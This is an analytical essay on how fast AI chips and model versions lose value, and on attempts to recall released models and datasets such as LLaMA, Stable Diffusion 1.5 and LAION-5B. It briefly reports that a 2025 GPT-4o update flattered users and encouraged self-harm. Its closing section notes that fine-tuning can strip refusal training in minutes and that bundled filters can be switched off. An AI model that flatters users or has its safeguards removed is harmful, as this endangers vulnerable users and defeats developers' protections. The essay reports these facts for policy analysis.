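Michael Burry, an investor known for predicting the American housing collapse of 2008, thinks that the largest technology companies depreciate their equipment over far too many years. In November 2025 he estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, and called the practice one of the most common frauds of the modern era. Server lives of three or four years used to be normal, and five or six is now standard, according to *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026). Microsoft, Alphabet and Oracle moved to six years between 2022 and 2024. Amazon did too, but in 2025 it went back to five for some equipment, citing the pace of AI development. In the same months, Meta lengthened its server lives from five years to five and a half.

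Other critics have suggested lives of two to three years. The short-seller Jim Chanos argued that, if this was right for Meta's AI chips, most of the company's reported profits were materially overstated. The Economist calculated that a three-year life would take $780 billion off the combined value of five big technology companies, if their share prices kept the same ratio to profits. DSHR's Blog warns lenders that a one-year-old chip is still worth 80% of its price on a five-year depreciation schedule, but a buyer who expects a much better model within months might offer 20%.

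*What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025) summarises three reasons the research firm Alpine Macro gave for considering these fears overstated. Better software had made the five-year-old A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch. Demand was growing for inference, the work of answering users' requests, which doesn't usually need the newest chips. China wanted far more AI chips than it could make or legally import. Alpine Macro also noted that Google was running seven- and eight-year-old chips of its own design at full capacity.

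Rents in 2026 have mostly supported Alpine Macro's view. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the rise in H100 prices partly to demand for Anthropic's Claude models and partly to wider use of open models such as GLM and Kimi K2.5, so released weights helped make older chips more valuable. In August CoreWeave signed a contract to rent out A100s until 2029. Customers still pay less for older chips, though. In Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, the median price for the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 to $5.45 an hour between October 2024 and November 2026. The price for the group that includes the A100 and H100 rose from $1.35 to $1.60, and the price for the oldest group fell from $1.77 to $1.06. These are only rough trends because the mix of chips and sellers in each group changed.

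Resale prices would be a more direct test, but *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) notes that the market for used AI chips is thin. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026) found H100 cards listed at $25,000 to $35,000 in July, but those are asking prices and don't show what a heavily used card would sell for.

Rents give a rough idea of what a used chip should be worth. After three years on a six-year schedule, Zeoli's H100 has a book value of $20,000. At $2.35 an hour, it would earn about $36,000 over its remaining three years, which is worth about $27,000 today to a buyer who wants a 15% annual return. If the rent fell back to $1.70, it would earn $24,000, worth about $18,000 to the same buyer. So a six-year life looks cautious at 2026 rents and slightly too generous at those of October 2025, just before Burry's warning. Even at the lower rent, the accounts might not show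 that the chip is worth less than its book value. American rules require a write-down only if an asset's expected cash earnings, with no allowance for the buyer's return, fall below its book value, and $24,000 is still above $20,000.

Burry's critics are right that chips last longer than two or three years, but he has a point about the early years. An H100 bought in 2023 earned half of its six-year cash total in the first two years, whereas straight-line depreciation charges only a third of the cost over that time. Cooper doesn't think the companies' estimates are unreasonable, and blames accounting rules for much of the problem. International rules, unlike American ones, require a company to depreciate the major parts of an asset separately, each over its own life.

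All the evidence from 2026 was gathered during a boom, and Alpine Macro's case depends heavily on demand. Bandwidth prices also looked healthy in July 2000. SiliconANGLE's *Forecasting the AI bubble* (2026) argues that it will take longer to find out whether the industry has built too much because of shortages of memory, chip packaging and power. Chip rents may be high only because many of the chips that companies have paid for aren't running yet.

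### Buildings, grid connections and power plants

About 60% of spending on AI infrastructure goes on computing hardware, according to *Portents Of Doom* (DSHR's Blog, 2026). The other 40% pays for things like land, buildings, cooling and electrical equipment, much of which can last for decades. During the telecom boom, companies put a larger share of their money into long-lived assets, because digging was expensive and they could add the lasers later, a few at a time.

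A data-centre building can become obsolete while still in good repair. Each generation of AI chips does more work per unit of electricity but also draws more power in total. Many older data centres couldn't take the latest systems because they lacked the wiring and cooling. A hall built for the chips of 2026 may suit the next few generations, or it may need an expensive refit.

The grid connection is probably the best equivalent of an empty conduit. It doesn't depend on any particular chip, and it is hard to get. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, warned in 2026 of growing bottlenecks in electricity and grid equipment. After a crash, a factory or a different kind of data centre could use the same connection if it moved to the site. A power plant built for a data centre has even more potential customers if it can sell to the grid, though one that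 serves only a remote campus might have none.

### What a fire sale would do

In a fire sale, most AI chips would probably stay where they are, though people often picture somebody carrying home a cheap server, as Doctorow remembers from San Francisco in 2001. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *The Second Contract*, observes that owners rarely move a rack once it has power, cooling and a network. Loan agreements at CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale also bar the companies from selling their GPU servers in the ordinary course of business. If one of them failed, its lenders would more likely sell whole sites or the entire business, as Global Crossing's creditors did, and most people would benefit by renting computing time from the new owner.

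A chip resold at a steep discount could be rented out very cheaply. Suppose a buyer gets Zeoli's H100, with its share of the server, for $4,000, or ten cents on the dollar. The buyers of Tyco's network and the 360networks cable paid an even smaller fraction of the original cost. If the chip is busy 70% of the time, recovering the price in two years takes $0.33 an hour, and adding the running cost brings the rent to $0.73, compared with $2.35 in March 2026. Anyone with a downloaded model could then run it for less than a third of the old price. But the chip would have to stay busy, which is hard to ensure in a glut.

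An H100 rented out at $0.73 an hour would take about 20 years to earn back its $40,000 price, so nobody would buy another at that price. A newer design could still compete if it did several times as much work per dollar, much as Sun's cheaper workstations displaced Lisp machines. But a collapse would leave Nvidia with less money to develop one.

Cheap computing could therefore last for some years. At the replacement rates measured on Delta, at least 95% of today's H100s would still work after six years. Without new investment, the supply of computing power would shrink slowly as chips failed, new software stopped supporting them and owners closed sites that didn't cover their running costs. Universities and small companies could afford far more computing than they can now, but renting 100,000 chips for several months to train a very large model would still be expensive.

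## Models on sale since 2024: weights that do not wear out but lose their market

Weights can't break the way a chip can, so if a model earns less as it ages, the whole loss must come from obsolescence. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) measured how fast individual model versions become obsolete, where a version is a fixed set of weights put on sale under a given name on a given date. A leading version's share of market revenue halved within twelve weeks and fell by 96% in a year.

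### What OpenRouter's customers bought

The sales took place on OpenRouter, an online marketplace that resells access to models from nearly every major developer. Customers pay the developer's list price plus a small fee, and can switch models by changing one string of text in their software. Developers charge by the token, a fragment of text that is often shorter than a word. *State of AI* (2026), OpenRouter's study of how people use models, covered 100 trillion tokens sent to both hosted and open models.

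OpenRouter publishes rankings that show how many tokens each model has processed. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the weekly history from 437 copies of these pages in the Internet Archive, and used OpenRouter's data service for the most recent weeks. Their main dataset runs from February 2024 to October 2026 and includes 358 model versions from 41 developers. They calculated each version's weekly revenue by multiplying its tokens by its list prices, then divided that by the revenue of all paid versions to get its share.

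They also needed a measure of quality that stayed comparable for almost three years, while old tests became too easy and new ones replaced them. They combined 40 sets of test results into one capability scale, linking old and new tests through models that had taken both. One unit on the scale is a standard deviation, a measure of spread, across all models with a price. The best model on sale improved by about one unit a year.

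Zhang and colleagues followed 62 "frontier" versions, each among the most capable tenth of those available when it arrived. They started in each version's fourth week because customers need some time to adopt a new model. The median version had lost half its revenue share twelve weeks later and three quarters of it after twenty.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet took in more than 80% of the marketplace's paid revenue in early 2025. Within four weeks of its successor's release that February, it had lost three quarters of its share, although its price never changed. GPT-4o's share climbed to 18% but was below 1% a year after launch. While GPT-4o was on sale, other developers released 74 versions of similar or greater capability.

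Chip owners accepted lower rents when better chips came out, but model developers mostly leave an old version's price unchanged and lose its customers. On OpenRouter, the price of a given level of capability fell by 71% a year, almost entirely because new versions offered more capability for the money.

### Who took the lost share

A version's share can fall because customers like it less or because they like something else more. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues used a reference group of versions that were at least 26 weeks old and hadn't changed in price. They assumed this group's appeal stayed constant, so if its combined share fell in a given week, the alternatives must have become more attractive. They used the token counts to identify which versions had gained.

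By this method, newer versions from rival developers took 84% of the share that a frontier version lost in its first year. The developer's own newer versions took 14%, and price changes to older versions had almost no effect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is therefore an unusual example, because it lost so much when its own successor arrived.

"Four fifths" is a fair but rough summary of the rivals' part. The 84% comes from only 28 versions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 63% to 112%. The figure can exceed 100% because a version may gain some appeal of its own while rivals take its customers. The estimate also depends on the minimum age used for the reference group. The rivals' part stays between 76% and 90% for minimums from 12 to 45 weeks but drops to 53% at 52 weeks. Customers may also prefer to stay with a developer they know, and allowing for that raises the part taken by the developer's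 own successors to about a third, with rivals still at 79%.

Zhang and colleagues found that older versions lost usage because applications replaced them with other models, not because the applications themselves became less popular. In usage records from 277 applications, those that relied on older versions grew slightly faster than the rest. A new frontier version typically entered an application's ten most-used models within a week or so of reaching OpenRouter.

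### Why revenue held up when share did not

Suppose a version earns $12,000 a week, which is 12% of a market worth $100,000 a week. A year later the market has grown to $1.2 million a week and the version's share has fallen to 1%, but it still earns $12,000 a week.

Something close to this happened on OpenRouter, where paid revenue grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year. The median version still on sale at the end of that year earned only 8% less than it had in its fourth week. Zhang and colleagues base their depreciation rate on market share to separate the effect of age from market growth, which benefits old and new versions alike. But a developer pays for electricity out of revenue, so revenue matters as well as share.

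The 8% fall probably understates the decline across the industry as a whole. It leaves out versions that developers had already withdrawn, and OpenRouter's revenue grew much faster than that of OpenAI or Anthropic. If the market had grown only as fast as those companies' total revenue, the median version's revenue would have fallen by 67% to 78%. Even with OpenRouter's own growth, a different definition of "frontier" raises the figure from 8% to 39%.

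A funding collapse could therefore hurt an old hosted model even if no better model appeared. During the boom, growth in customer spending has offset most of the share that old versions lost on OpenRouter. If spending stopped growing, a version that lost half its share would also lose half its revenue.

### Nine weeks in programming, much longer in translation

OpenRouter sorts requests into twelve uses, and model versions lose share at very different speeds in each. The table shows how long a frontier version's share of tokens takes to halve (its half-life) in eight of these uses.

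| Use | Share of classified tokens | Half-life |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 50.7% | 9 weeks |
| Technology | 21.7% | 14 weeks |
| Science | 10.3% | 15 weeks |
| Role-play | 9.7% | 29 weeks |
| Finance | 2.5% | 19 weeks |
| Legal | 0.9% | 22 weeks |
| Translation | 0.9% | No measurable decay |
| Health | 0.8% | 38 weeks |

Since programming makes up half the traffic, the twelve-week figure for the whole marketplace mostly describes programmers. They have good reason to switch models, because a coding agent fails when its model makes a mistake it can't recover from. The largest coding agents also process trillions of tokens a week, so the benefit of even a small improvement soon outweighs the work of testing a new model.

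In 2026, versions more than a year old handled 12% of translation tokens and 0.2% of programming tokens. Translation models also lose customers eventually, but the decline is harder to see because customers keep adopting a version for most of its first year. After its peak, the typical version's share in translation falls with a half-life of roughly 60 weeks, several times as long as in programming.

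### A formula for the decay

Zhang and colleagues explain these differences with a standard economic model of how people choose between products. Leaving aside price and other features, a version's share depends on its capability *k* relative to everything else on offer:

share of version *i* = e^(θ*kᵢ*) ÷ the sum of e^(θ*k*) over all the options

θ (theta) measures how sensitive customers are to capability. Across OpenRouter it was 2.74, so a version one unit more capable than another would have about fifteen times the other's share, all else being equal.

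A released version's capability is fixed, so the top of the fraction never changes. The bottom grows as rivals improve. If all the alternatives improve at the same rate *g*, and the version's own share is *s*, its share decays at the rate:

decay = θ × (1 − *s*) × *g*

The formula multiplies the sensitivity of demand to capability by one minus the version's own share and by the growth of rivals' capability. The second factor is included because a version loses customers only to the part of the market it doesn't already hold. Most versions have such small shares that this factor is close to one.

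For programming, θ was 3.03 and the average capability of the paid models in use grew by 1.04 units a year. With a middle term of about 0.97, the decay is 3.06 a year, or 0.059 a week. Dividing ln 2 (about 0.693) by 0.059 gives a half-life of nearly 12 weeks.

The formula predicted decay well on average. Across the twelve uses, measured decay was about 0.96 times the prediction, with a 95% interval from 0.77 to 1.10. Zhang and colleagues had estimated θ from data up to May 2025, and the formula did about as well for versions that arrived later, though with a wider margin of error. It was less accurate for particular uses. Programming versions decayed by 0.081 a week, faster than predicted, and translation versions were predicted to lose about 3% of their share a week but didn't.

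### If rivals slowed down

A funding collapse would probably leave developers with less money to train better models. If programming models then improved at a quarter of their boom-time pace, the predicted decay in a version's share would fall from 0.059 to about 0.015 a week, and the half-life would rise from 12 weeks to about 47. After a year, a version would still have 46% of its original share, compared with 5% at the old pace. If the calculation started from the measured decay of 0.081, the half-life would rise from 9 weeks to 34.

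So a collapse that slowed new models would prolong the useful life of those already released. This is an inference from the formula, which Zhang and colleagues did not apply to a funding collapse. It assumes that nothing but rivals' progress changes.

In a real collapse, customers with less money might also care more about price and less about capability. That would lower θ and make old versions last even longer, unless newer ones were cheaper to run. This sensitivity has already fallen during the boom, from 3.19 before May 2025 to 2.56 afterwards, perhaps because most of the traffic now goes to a few versions that are about equally good. The slowdown would take effect gradually. Customers take about five and a half weeks to make half of their adjustment to a new release, so models released just before the money ran out would keep gaining share for months.

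A more serious problem is that the boom has had almost no quiet periods in which to test the idea. In the four weeks after a comparable rival appeared, a version's share fell by about 23% on average. Zhang and colleagues found only 310 four-week windows without such a release, and shares fell by about 21% in those too. Most of these windows involved versions far from the frontier, whose customers may still have been moving to models released earlier, so they are weak evidence of how a leading model would fare in a long lull. But they don't support the idea, so the case for it depends on the formula and on the differences between uses.

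Zhang and colleagues calculated what would happen if every closed developer stopped improving its models while an open alternative kept advancing at the frontier's pace. Each developer's share would halve about every 16 months. However, their "open alternative" is a loose category that, in the data, consists of free services, models without test results and many small models. Developers of open models also need money for chips and staff, so if a collapse in investment reached them too, the frontier would advance more slowly and existing versions would keep their market longer.

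### A version ages faster than what its developer learned

The money spent on a model also pays for data, methods, software and partly trained models that the developer can reuse. Zhang and colleagues treat these as a second asset, separate from the version on sale.

They give both rates in log points, a unit based on natural logarithms. A version depreciates at 3.2 log points a year, which leaves e^−3.2, or 4%, of its original value after a year. That is about ten times as fast as the biggest technology companies write off their servers. The capability that a developer carries into its next models depreciates at 0.5 to 0.7 log points a year, which leaves 50% to 61% of it after a year.

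The slower rate comes from 47 releases that clearly improved their developer's position relative to the five leading developers. The average lead fell from 0.51 units in the month of release to 0.33 after six months and 0.20 after a year, as others caught up. The estimate is rough, with one version of the calculation giving 0.74 log points and a 90% interval from 0.17 to 1.42. It also measures a lead over competitors, and the underlying knowledge may last much longer than that lead.

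The research group Epoch AI similarly argues that even if GPT-5 didn't earn back its costs, the research behind it probably helped OpenAI build later models. Without that research as a second asset, the economics would look very bad. Zhang and colleagues estimate that, with a 60% margin on sales, a version must be selling at an annual rate of 2.6 to 3.1 times its cost within about a month of launch to pay for itself. For a $1 billion training run, that is around $3 billion a year. Developers can justify the expense partly because they make several versions from one large training run.

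This arrangement works as long as there is a next model to pay for. By the same estimates, at least three quarters of developers' yearly spending on versions only replaces value that competition has destroyed. A developer that ran out of money would have an ageing version on sale and a good deal of knowledge it couldn't afford to use. No developer publishes how its spending divides between these two assets, so the split for the boom as a whole is unknown.

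### Retired models and downloaded ones

Developers eventually stop serving old versions. Across 141 versions from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral, the median time from release to shutdown was 16 months, ranging from 10 months at Google to 18 at OpenAI. By the time the developer announced the retirement, typically 11 months after release, the median version had fallen to 2.5% of its peak share and had already earned 88% of its lifetime revenue on OpenRouter.

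When a company retires a model, users lose access even if they still want it. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, requests to a retired Claude model fail. Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet on October 28, 2025, months after it had dominated OpenRouter. OpenAI will shut down the original GPT-5 on December 11, 2026, sixteen months after its release. Customers who paid to train their own variants of an OpenAI model lose them on the same day as the original, although OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity to keep an old model running.

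Consumers can lose access to a model before developers do. According to eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the ChatGPT app on February 13, 2026 but kept it available to developers. OpenAI is due to retire the remaining developer versions of GPT-4o in January 2027. When it announced in May 2026 that o3 and GPT-4.5 would also leave ChatGPT, it mentioned their limited usage and the need to serve newer models better.

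Keeping a model available takes chips and staff even when few people use it. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* attributes retirements to the cost and complexity of maintaining public access. The Decoder reports that the cost rises roughly in line with the number of models on offer, and that Anthropic made an exception for the popular Opus 3 without promising the same for later models.

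A collapse would give developers reasons both to keep old models and to retire them. Developers retire old models largely to free chips for new ones, so they would have less reason to do so if they had idle chips and fewer new models. But a company short of cash might close every service that lost money, and an old model with few users could easily be one of them.

Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, so that it could offer the models again. This protects old models when they are retired, but much less if the company goes bankrupt, because someone else might then decide what happens to the files.

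An open model doesn't depend on its developer in this way, because any company with suitable chips can serve it. OpenRouter listed 74 such providers in July 2026, up from 41 in December 2024. Zhang and colleagues compared prices for 43 open models available from both their developers and other hosts. The developer typically charged 3.7 times as much as the cheapest host, so customers might save money if the developer disappeared. Open models still lose hosts as they age, because hosts also prefer to use their chips for whatever sells. Once the last host drops a model, people who want it have to run it themselves.

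The open models available after a crash would also be closer to the frontier than open models were a few years ago. In early 2024, the best open model on the market was 0.76 units behind the best model of any kind, and by spring 2026 the gap was 0.39. The frontier advances about one unit a year, so the lag shrank from about nine months to four and a half. With θ at 2.74 and all else equal, the better model's share would fall from eight times the open model's to about three times. If developers then failed and their hosted models went offline, people who had downloaded the best open model would have something close to what they had lost.

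### Customers and uses missing from the sales data

OpenRouter's customers are mostly software developers who chose it because it makes switching easy. Its data don't include large companies with negotiated contracts or people who use a developer's own app. Zhang and colleagues expect company contracts to last longer, since a firm that has tested a model and built it into its systems won't replace it every few weeks. In consumer apps, they expect old versions to lose users at least as quickly as on OpenRouter, because the developer usually makes the new model the default on release day.

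Outsiders disagree about how loyal corporate customers are. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analysis for investors, argues that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, is so deeply embedded in companies' systems that a better model elsewhere wouldn't replace it. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), Matt Rogers, who runs the food-waste company Mill, calls the risk of companies switching to cheaper models "existential" and says some open models are just as good. Rogers' comment is one customer's opinion, and PitchBook's argument is about loyalty to a tool, which a company can keep for years while the model inside it changes every few months. The half-life of twelve weeks is therefore probably too short for a model that a company has built into its own software, but may be about right for one inside a product that updates itself.

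Revenue is an even worse guide to the harm an old model can do. A version's market share depends on how it compares with its rivals, but someone writing a fraudulent email needs only a model that is good enough. A version with 1% of OpenRouter's tokens in October 2026 would still have processed 1.6 trillion tokens a week, more than 130 times what the entire marketplace handled in February 2024. These figures also leave out people who run downloaded models on their own computers. Further training can give old weights new abilities.

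Some harmful uses, such as fraud in a foreign language, probably resemble translation, where a year-old model is often good enough. Breaking into a well-defended network is more like programming, because the defenders can use newer models to find and repair their weaknesses, and an attacker with an old model may fall behind. If a collapse slowed the arrival of better models, both sides would use old ones for longer. The attacker's downloaded copy would keep working, but a defender who relied on a hosted model could lose it at a few months' notice.

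## LLaMA, Stable Diffusion and LAION-5B: attempts to withdraw what was released

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open model that people download more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares the two models to show why open weights spread irreversibly. Several developers have still tried to withdraw what they released, with partial success.

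### LLaMA: a leak and 403 repositories

On February 24, 2023, Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion weights each, only to researchers at institutions, government agencies and non-governmental organisations. They had to apply and accept a licence that ruled out commercial use. A week later someone posted a link to the whole package on the anonymous forum 4chan, as *Runaway LLaMA* recounts.

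The link used BitTorrent, a system in which people download pieces of a file from one another's computers. No central server holds the file, so there was no single company Meta could ask to delete it. Users also put the model on GitHub and Hugging Face, which do respond to such requests. CyberScoop reported that several torrents soon offered the model, and that someone had proposed adding a torrent link to Meta's GitHub page.

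On March 20 an agent for Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice about one repository, a shared folder of files, that was hosting LLaMA or helping people download it. The agent said that most or all of the copies other users had made of the repository also infringed Meta's rights. GitHub applied the notice to the entire network of 403 repositories, which closed hundreds of easy routes to the model but did not affect the torrents.

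Meta was in a better legal position than most developers who want to withdraw a model, since its licence had never allowed recipients to share the weights, but it still couldn't get them out of circulation. In July 2023 it released the weights of a successor, Llama 2, which was better and which most companies could use legally. That release probably reduced interest in the leaked files more than the takedown notices had.

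Withdrawing a release faster doesn't solve the problem. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers released the language model WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had forgotten to run a required test for toxic output. By then several people had downloaded it and reuploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*.

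### Stable Diffusion 1.5: two takedowns and a company in trouble

Stable Diffusion generates pictures from text and is small enough to run on a home computer with a good graphics card. Researchers at the start-up Runway and a Munich university developed it, and Stability AI, another start-up, provided the computing power. In October 2022, Runway posted version 1.5 on Hugging Face. Stability AI asked the site to take it down, calling it a leak of its intellectual property.

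In *Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face employee julien-c publicly announced Stability AI's takedown request and invited Stability AI and Runway to respond there. Runway's chief executive denied any breach and thanked Stability AI for donating the computing power. Stability AI then withdrew its request. One commenter reported downloading the model while reading the argument, so the publicity had led to at least one more copy.

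Stable Diffusion's licence made a later recall even less likely to work. It gave everyone who received the model a perpetual and irrevocable right to copy, modify and share it, whereas people who shared LLaMA were breaking Meta's terms.

Stability AI nearly ran out of money in early 2024. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, resigned as chief executive in March, several of the researchers behind Stable Diffusion left, and new investors rescued the company in June. Anyone with a copy of version 1.5 could still run it, because it runs without anything from Stability AI. But the company survived, so its crisis is only a partial test of whether a model can remain usable after its developer is gone.

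Runway removed the original page for version 1.5 from Hugging Face on August 29, 2024, and called this a "planned deprecation" of research models that nobody was actively maintaining, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Days earlier, David Evan Harris of the University of California, Berkeley, had asked Runway why the model was still public. Stanford researchers had identified it as the most popular model for generating explicit images.

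Copies were easy to find afterwards, even on the same website. In the forum thread *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, user aki0327 couldn't open Runway's page to accept the licence, and someone replied with the address of another Hugging Face page with the same contents. A second copy, Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, carries a notice that it is a mirror of the page Runway had abandoned.

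Stability AI's own pages for Stable Diffusion 2 and 2.1 later disappeared from Hugging Face too, and users, including one in the middle of a project, couldn't find out why. Others pointed to unofficial copies and advised downloading all the files, about 101 gigabytes, before the copies disappeared as well.

### LAION-5B and the models trained on it

Stable Diffusion was trained on images listed in LAION-5B, a dataset that the German non-profit LAION published in 2022. The dataset had 5.85 billion entries, each pairing a caption with the web address of an image rather than the image itself. Its creators estimated that ten machines could download all the images in a week. A full recall would therefore have had to reach every copy of the dataset and every collection of images downloaded with it.

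In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than 3,000 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material through the dataset's links. It confirmed about a third of them, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online*. LAION responded that it had filtered the data for illegal content before publishing it, but the filters had missed some. It immediately took the dataset offline and asked users to stop using it and delete their copies, as heise online's *RE-LAION-5B* reports, but it couldn't check whether they did.

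LAION published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on August 30, 2024 (LAION, 2024). Stanford and two child-protection organisations, the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, had helped it check the dataset against lists of known abuse material. LAION removed 2,236 links, or about one in 2.5 million. Researchers who needed the dataset for ordinary work could get nearly all of it legally, which gave them little reason to keep the old version.

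Withdrawing and reissuing the dataset did not change models already trained on the first version, because deleting links from a list does not alter a model's weights. David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, commended LAION's improvements but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models" that could still produce abuse images. Runway had taken down Stable Diffusion 1.5 the day before the reissue, eight months after Thiel's report. Casper and colleagues note that by 2026, modified open image models had become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child abuse.

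A developer could train a replacement from scratch on the cleaned data, but that costs far more than editing a list, and the old weights would still be available.

### Face datasets that researchers kept using

*Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) examines what happened to two collections of images of people after their creators retracted them in April 2019 following criticism over privacy. MS-Celeb-1M was Microsoft's set of celebrity photographs. DukeMTMC came from cameras on the campus of Duke University, and researchers used it to develop software that follows people from one camera to the next.

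Peng and colleagues listed the datasets and models that others had derived from each collection, gathered the papers that cited any of them, and read a 20% sample to see which had used the data.

| | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Could people still get the original? | Yes, from two public archives | No copy found |
| Derived datasets still available with original images | 5 | 2 |
| GitHub repositories still offering models trained on it | 20 | None found |
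| Uses in the sampled papers from 2020 | 54 | 73 |

Scaling up from the sample gives roughly 270 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 365 of DukeMTMC in 2020. Peng and colleagues consider their counts lower bounds because they couldn't find every derived dataset. But some of the papers must have been under way before the retraction, so the numbers don't show how many researchers started using the data afterward.

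DukeMTMC had more uses even though its original files seemed to have vanished. Most researchers had never needed those files. They used a smaller dataset of cropped pictures of pedestrians, which somebody else had made from the original and which stayed online after the original was withdrawn.

The creators also gave confusing reasons, or none. Microsoft told a journalist that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M because "the research challenge is over". One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised for breaking the university's rules on research with human subjects. The apology did not appear on the dataset's own page, which had stopped working. Microsoft's removal of its page also took down the official copy of the licence, which prohibited people from passing the data on. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) found still no standard way to withdraw a dataset, and recommended leaving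 a clear warning at its old download address.

Use of MS-Celeb-1M may have fallen later. Peng and colleagues had found 21 GitHub repositories with models trained on the dataset, 20 of them still available when they checked. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) reports a December 2022 search that found only four projects using it. That search relied on Google and may have missed some, so the drop is only suggestive, but it fits the general pattern that researchers move on to newer data, particularly when reviewers might object to the old.

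### Image models deleted from hosting sites

In 2025 and 2026 the largest withdrawals involved small image models, usually versions of Stable Diffusion or its successors further trained for a particular subject. In May 2025 the hosting site Civitai, under pressure from payment processors, announced a ban on models designed to imitate real people and gave uploaders a short time before deletion. Users organised on the chat service Discord to archive the models and moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The warning was fair to people with legitimate work on the site, but it also gave everyone else time to copy the models.

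*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) concludes that a host's early policies have lasting effects, because a later ban can't remove models that people have already downloaded. Two studies from 2026 measured how many deleted models people could still get.

*Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) examines models on eight hosting sites that the models' makers advertised for uses the main sites prohibit or restrict, mostly sexual images. The eight sites themselves had mirrored 41% of these models from one another. Wang and colleagues found 8,318 such models on one site that acts as an archive. Civitai had already banned 997 (12%) of them. Many models moved from Civitai to the archive on April 24, 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its rules.

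*From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) examined models that users of a 4chan board shared for making sexual images of real people without their consent. Nearly all the links led to a single archive. Of the models shared there, 63% had been deleted from their original host at least once, yet people could still download them.

Neither percentage measures how many deleted models survive, because Cui and colleagues counted only links that still worked, and a model that disappeared without leaving a copy couldn't appear in either study. Perhaps most deleted models are gone for good, especially those that few people wanted. But the studies do show that someone looking for a banned model has a good chance of finding one that meets their needs.

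### What withdrawal achieves

Even so, taking a model off the main hosts greatly reduces how many people get it. Suppose 100,000 people have a model when its developer withdraws it, and 100,000 more people would have downloaded it each month. If the withdrawal prevents 90% of the new downloads, 220,000 people will have the model a year later instead of 1.3 million. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) accordingly holds hosting sites more responsible than developers for how accessible harmful models are, though it acknowledges that some remained available after removals.

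The effect of withdrawing a release depends on who stops using it as much as on how many people do. A company's lawyers won't let it build a product on leaked weights, and a university won't want a dataset known to contain links to illegal images. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) warns that merely downloading some datasets can create legal liability. A professional fraudster worries less about legal risk. Withdrawal therefore works best on people who were unlikely to do much harm, which makes it a poor way to stop determined criminals. But many people who misuse image models are not determined. A teenager who would use a tool on a popular website to humiliate a classmate may not bother to find an archived copy and install the software.

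The same obstacles hinder useful work, because someone trying to repeat an old experiment may need the exact model or dataset that has disappeared. Peng and colleagues cite the critics Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen, who argued that researchers need access to problematic datasets to study the systems trained on them.

A withdrawn model also stops getting updates from its developer. The file itself needs few updates, but the software used to run it keeps changing, and someone has to keep the two compatible. Volunteers do this for popular models, as they did for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Less popular models gradually become too much trouble to run, and fewer people want to try as better ones come out. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* recommends using this process deliberately. A developer can slow a harmful model's spread by withdrawing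 it, and make it obsolete sooner by offering a safer replacement.

Hosts could also enforce removals better. They can recognise an exact copy by its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents, but changing a single weight produces a different hash. More complex methods try to identify which model a copy was derived from, using its weights or a hidden mark in them. The Institute thinks people could get around these methods with some effort, and that the main obstacle for now is getting hosting sites to adopt them.

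A funding collapse could cause a much larger, unplanned withdrawal. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that Hugging Face alone hosted more than 200,000 text-generating models in July 2025. If a host of that size closed, the famous models would reappear elsewhere within hours, because thousands of people have copies. Many of the others might survive only on a few forgotten drives, or not at all.

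### Safeguards that have to be in the weights

A developer who hosts a model can add a filter after discovering a problem, or ban a customer who misuses the model. A developer who releases a model has to build in any protection beforehand, and that protection has to withstand methods people invent years later. Licences do little to prevent misuse. Özcan and colleagues point to reports that Chinese researchers used Meta's open models for military purposes, which the licence prohibited.

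Developers often publish separate filters with a model to block harmful requests or answers. Anyone running the model can switch them off, so they mainly prevent accidents and misuse by people with little technical skill. Training a model to refuse harmful requests puts the protection into the weights, but further training easily removes it. According to the UK AI Security Institute, training on a few dozen examples could undo even refusals designed to resist removal, and could do so in minutes. Özcan and colleagues add that people can weaken a model's safeguards by accident while adapting it for a harmless purpose, and standard tests often miss the damage.

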